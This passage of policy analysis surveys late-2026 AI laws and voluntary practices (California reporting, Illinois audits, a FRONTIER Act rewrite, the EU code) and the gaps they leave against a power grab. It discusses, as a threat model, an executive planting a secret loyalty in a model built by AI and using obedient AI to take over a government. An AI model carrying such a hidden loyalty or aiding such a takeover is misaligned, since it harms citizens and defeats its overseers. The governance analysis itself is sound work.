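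Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't search them for signs of a plot, and finding any depends on a few state officials reading them closely. But a president who was plotting with an AI company would find it harder to silence those officials than to silence a federal agency.

Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, leading developers must have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditor won't judge whether the framework is adequate. A company whose framework never mentions secret loyalties could pass without anyone checking for them. CSIS reports that New York dropped the audit requirement and whistleblower protection from its law before the final version.

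| Measure | Law by late 2026 | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | California, with confidential quarterly summaries | Some companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does |
| Outside audits | Illinois from 2028, against the company's own framework | The EU's code of practice expects outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Logs | Several laws require companies to keep compliance documents, but CSIS lists no duty to log executives' instructions to AI | Left to each company |
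| Whistleblower protection | California for employees, and the EU through a general directive | Internal reporting channels |

Five leading American developers have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before public release. These agreements do little about a model that a company keeps for itself, which is the kind a plotter with exclusive access would use.

Congress may fill part of that gap. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI that builds new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Forethought expects that once AI builds models this way, a chief executive could plant a loyalty in one without any employee noticing. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger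 state laws in place, so it couldn't cancel the Illinois audits even if its own requirements were weaker.

None of the American frontier laws that CSIS compares lists a seizure of power among the risks that companies must manage. They cover weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that AI commits with little human control, and in most cases AI that escapes its developer's control. They also set high thresholds for harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A bloodless takeover of a government by an executive using obedient AI might not meet any of these definitions. The EU's code of practice comes closer because it includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. American legislators could add unlawful seizures of power to their lists with little extra work for companies, which already have to write the frameworks and reports.
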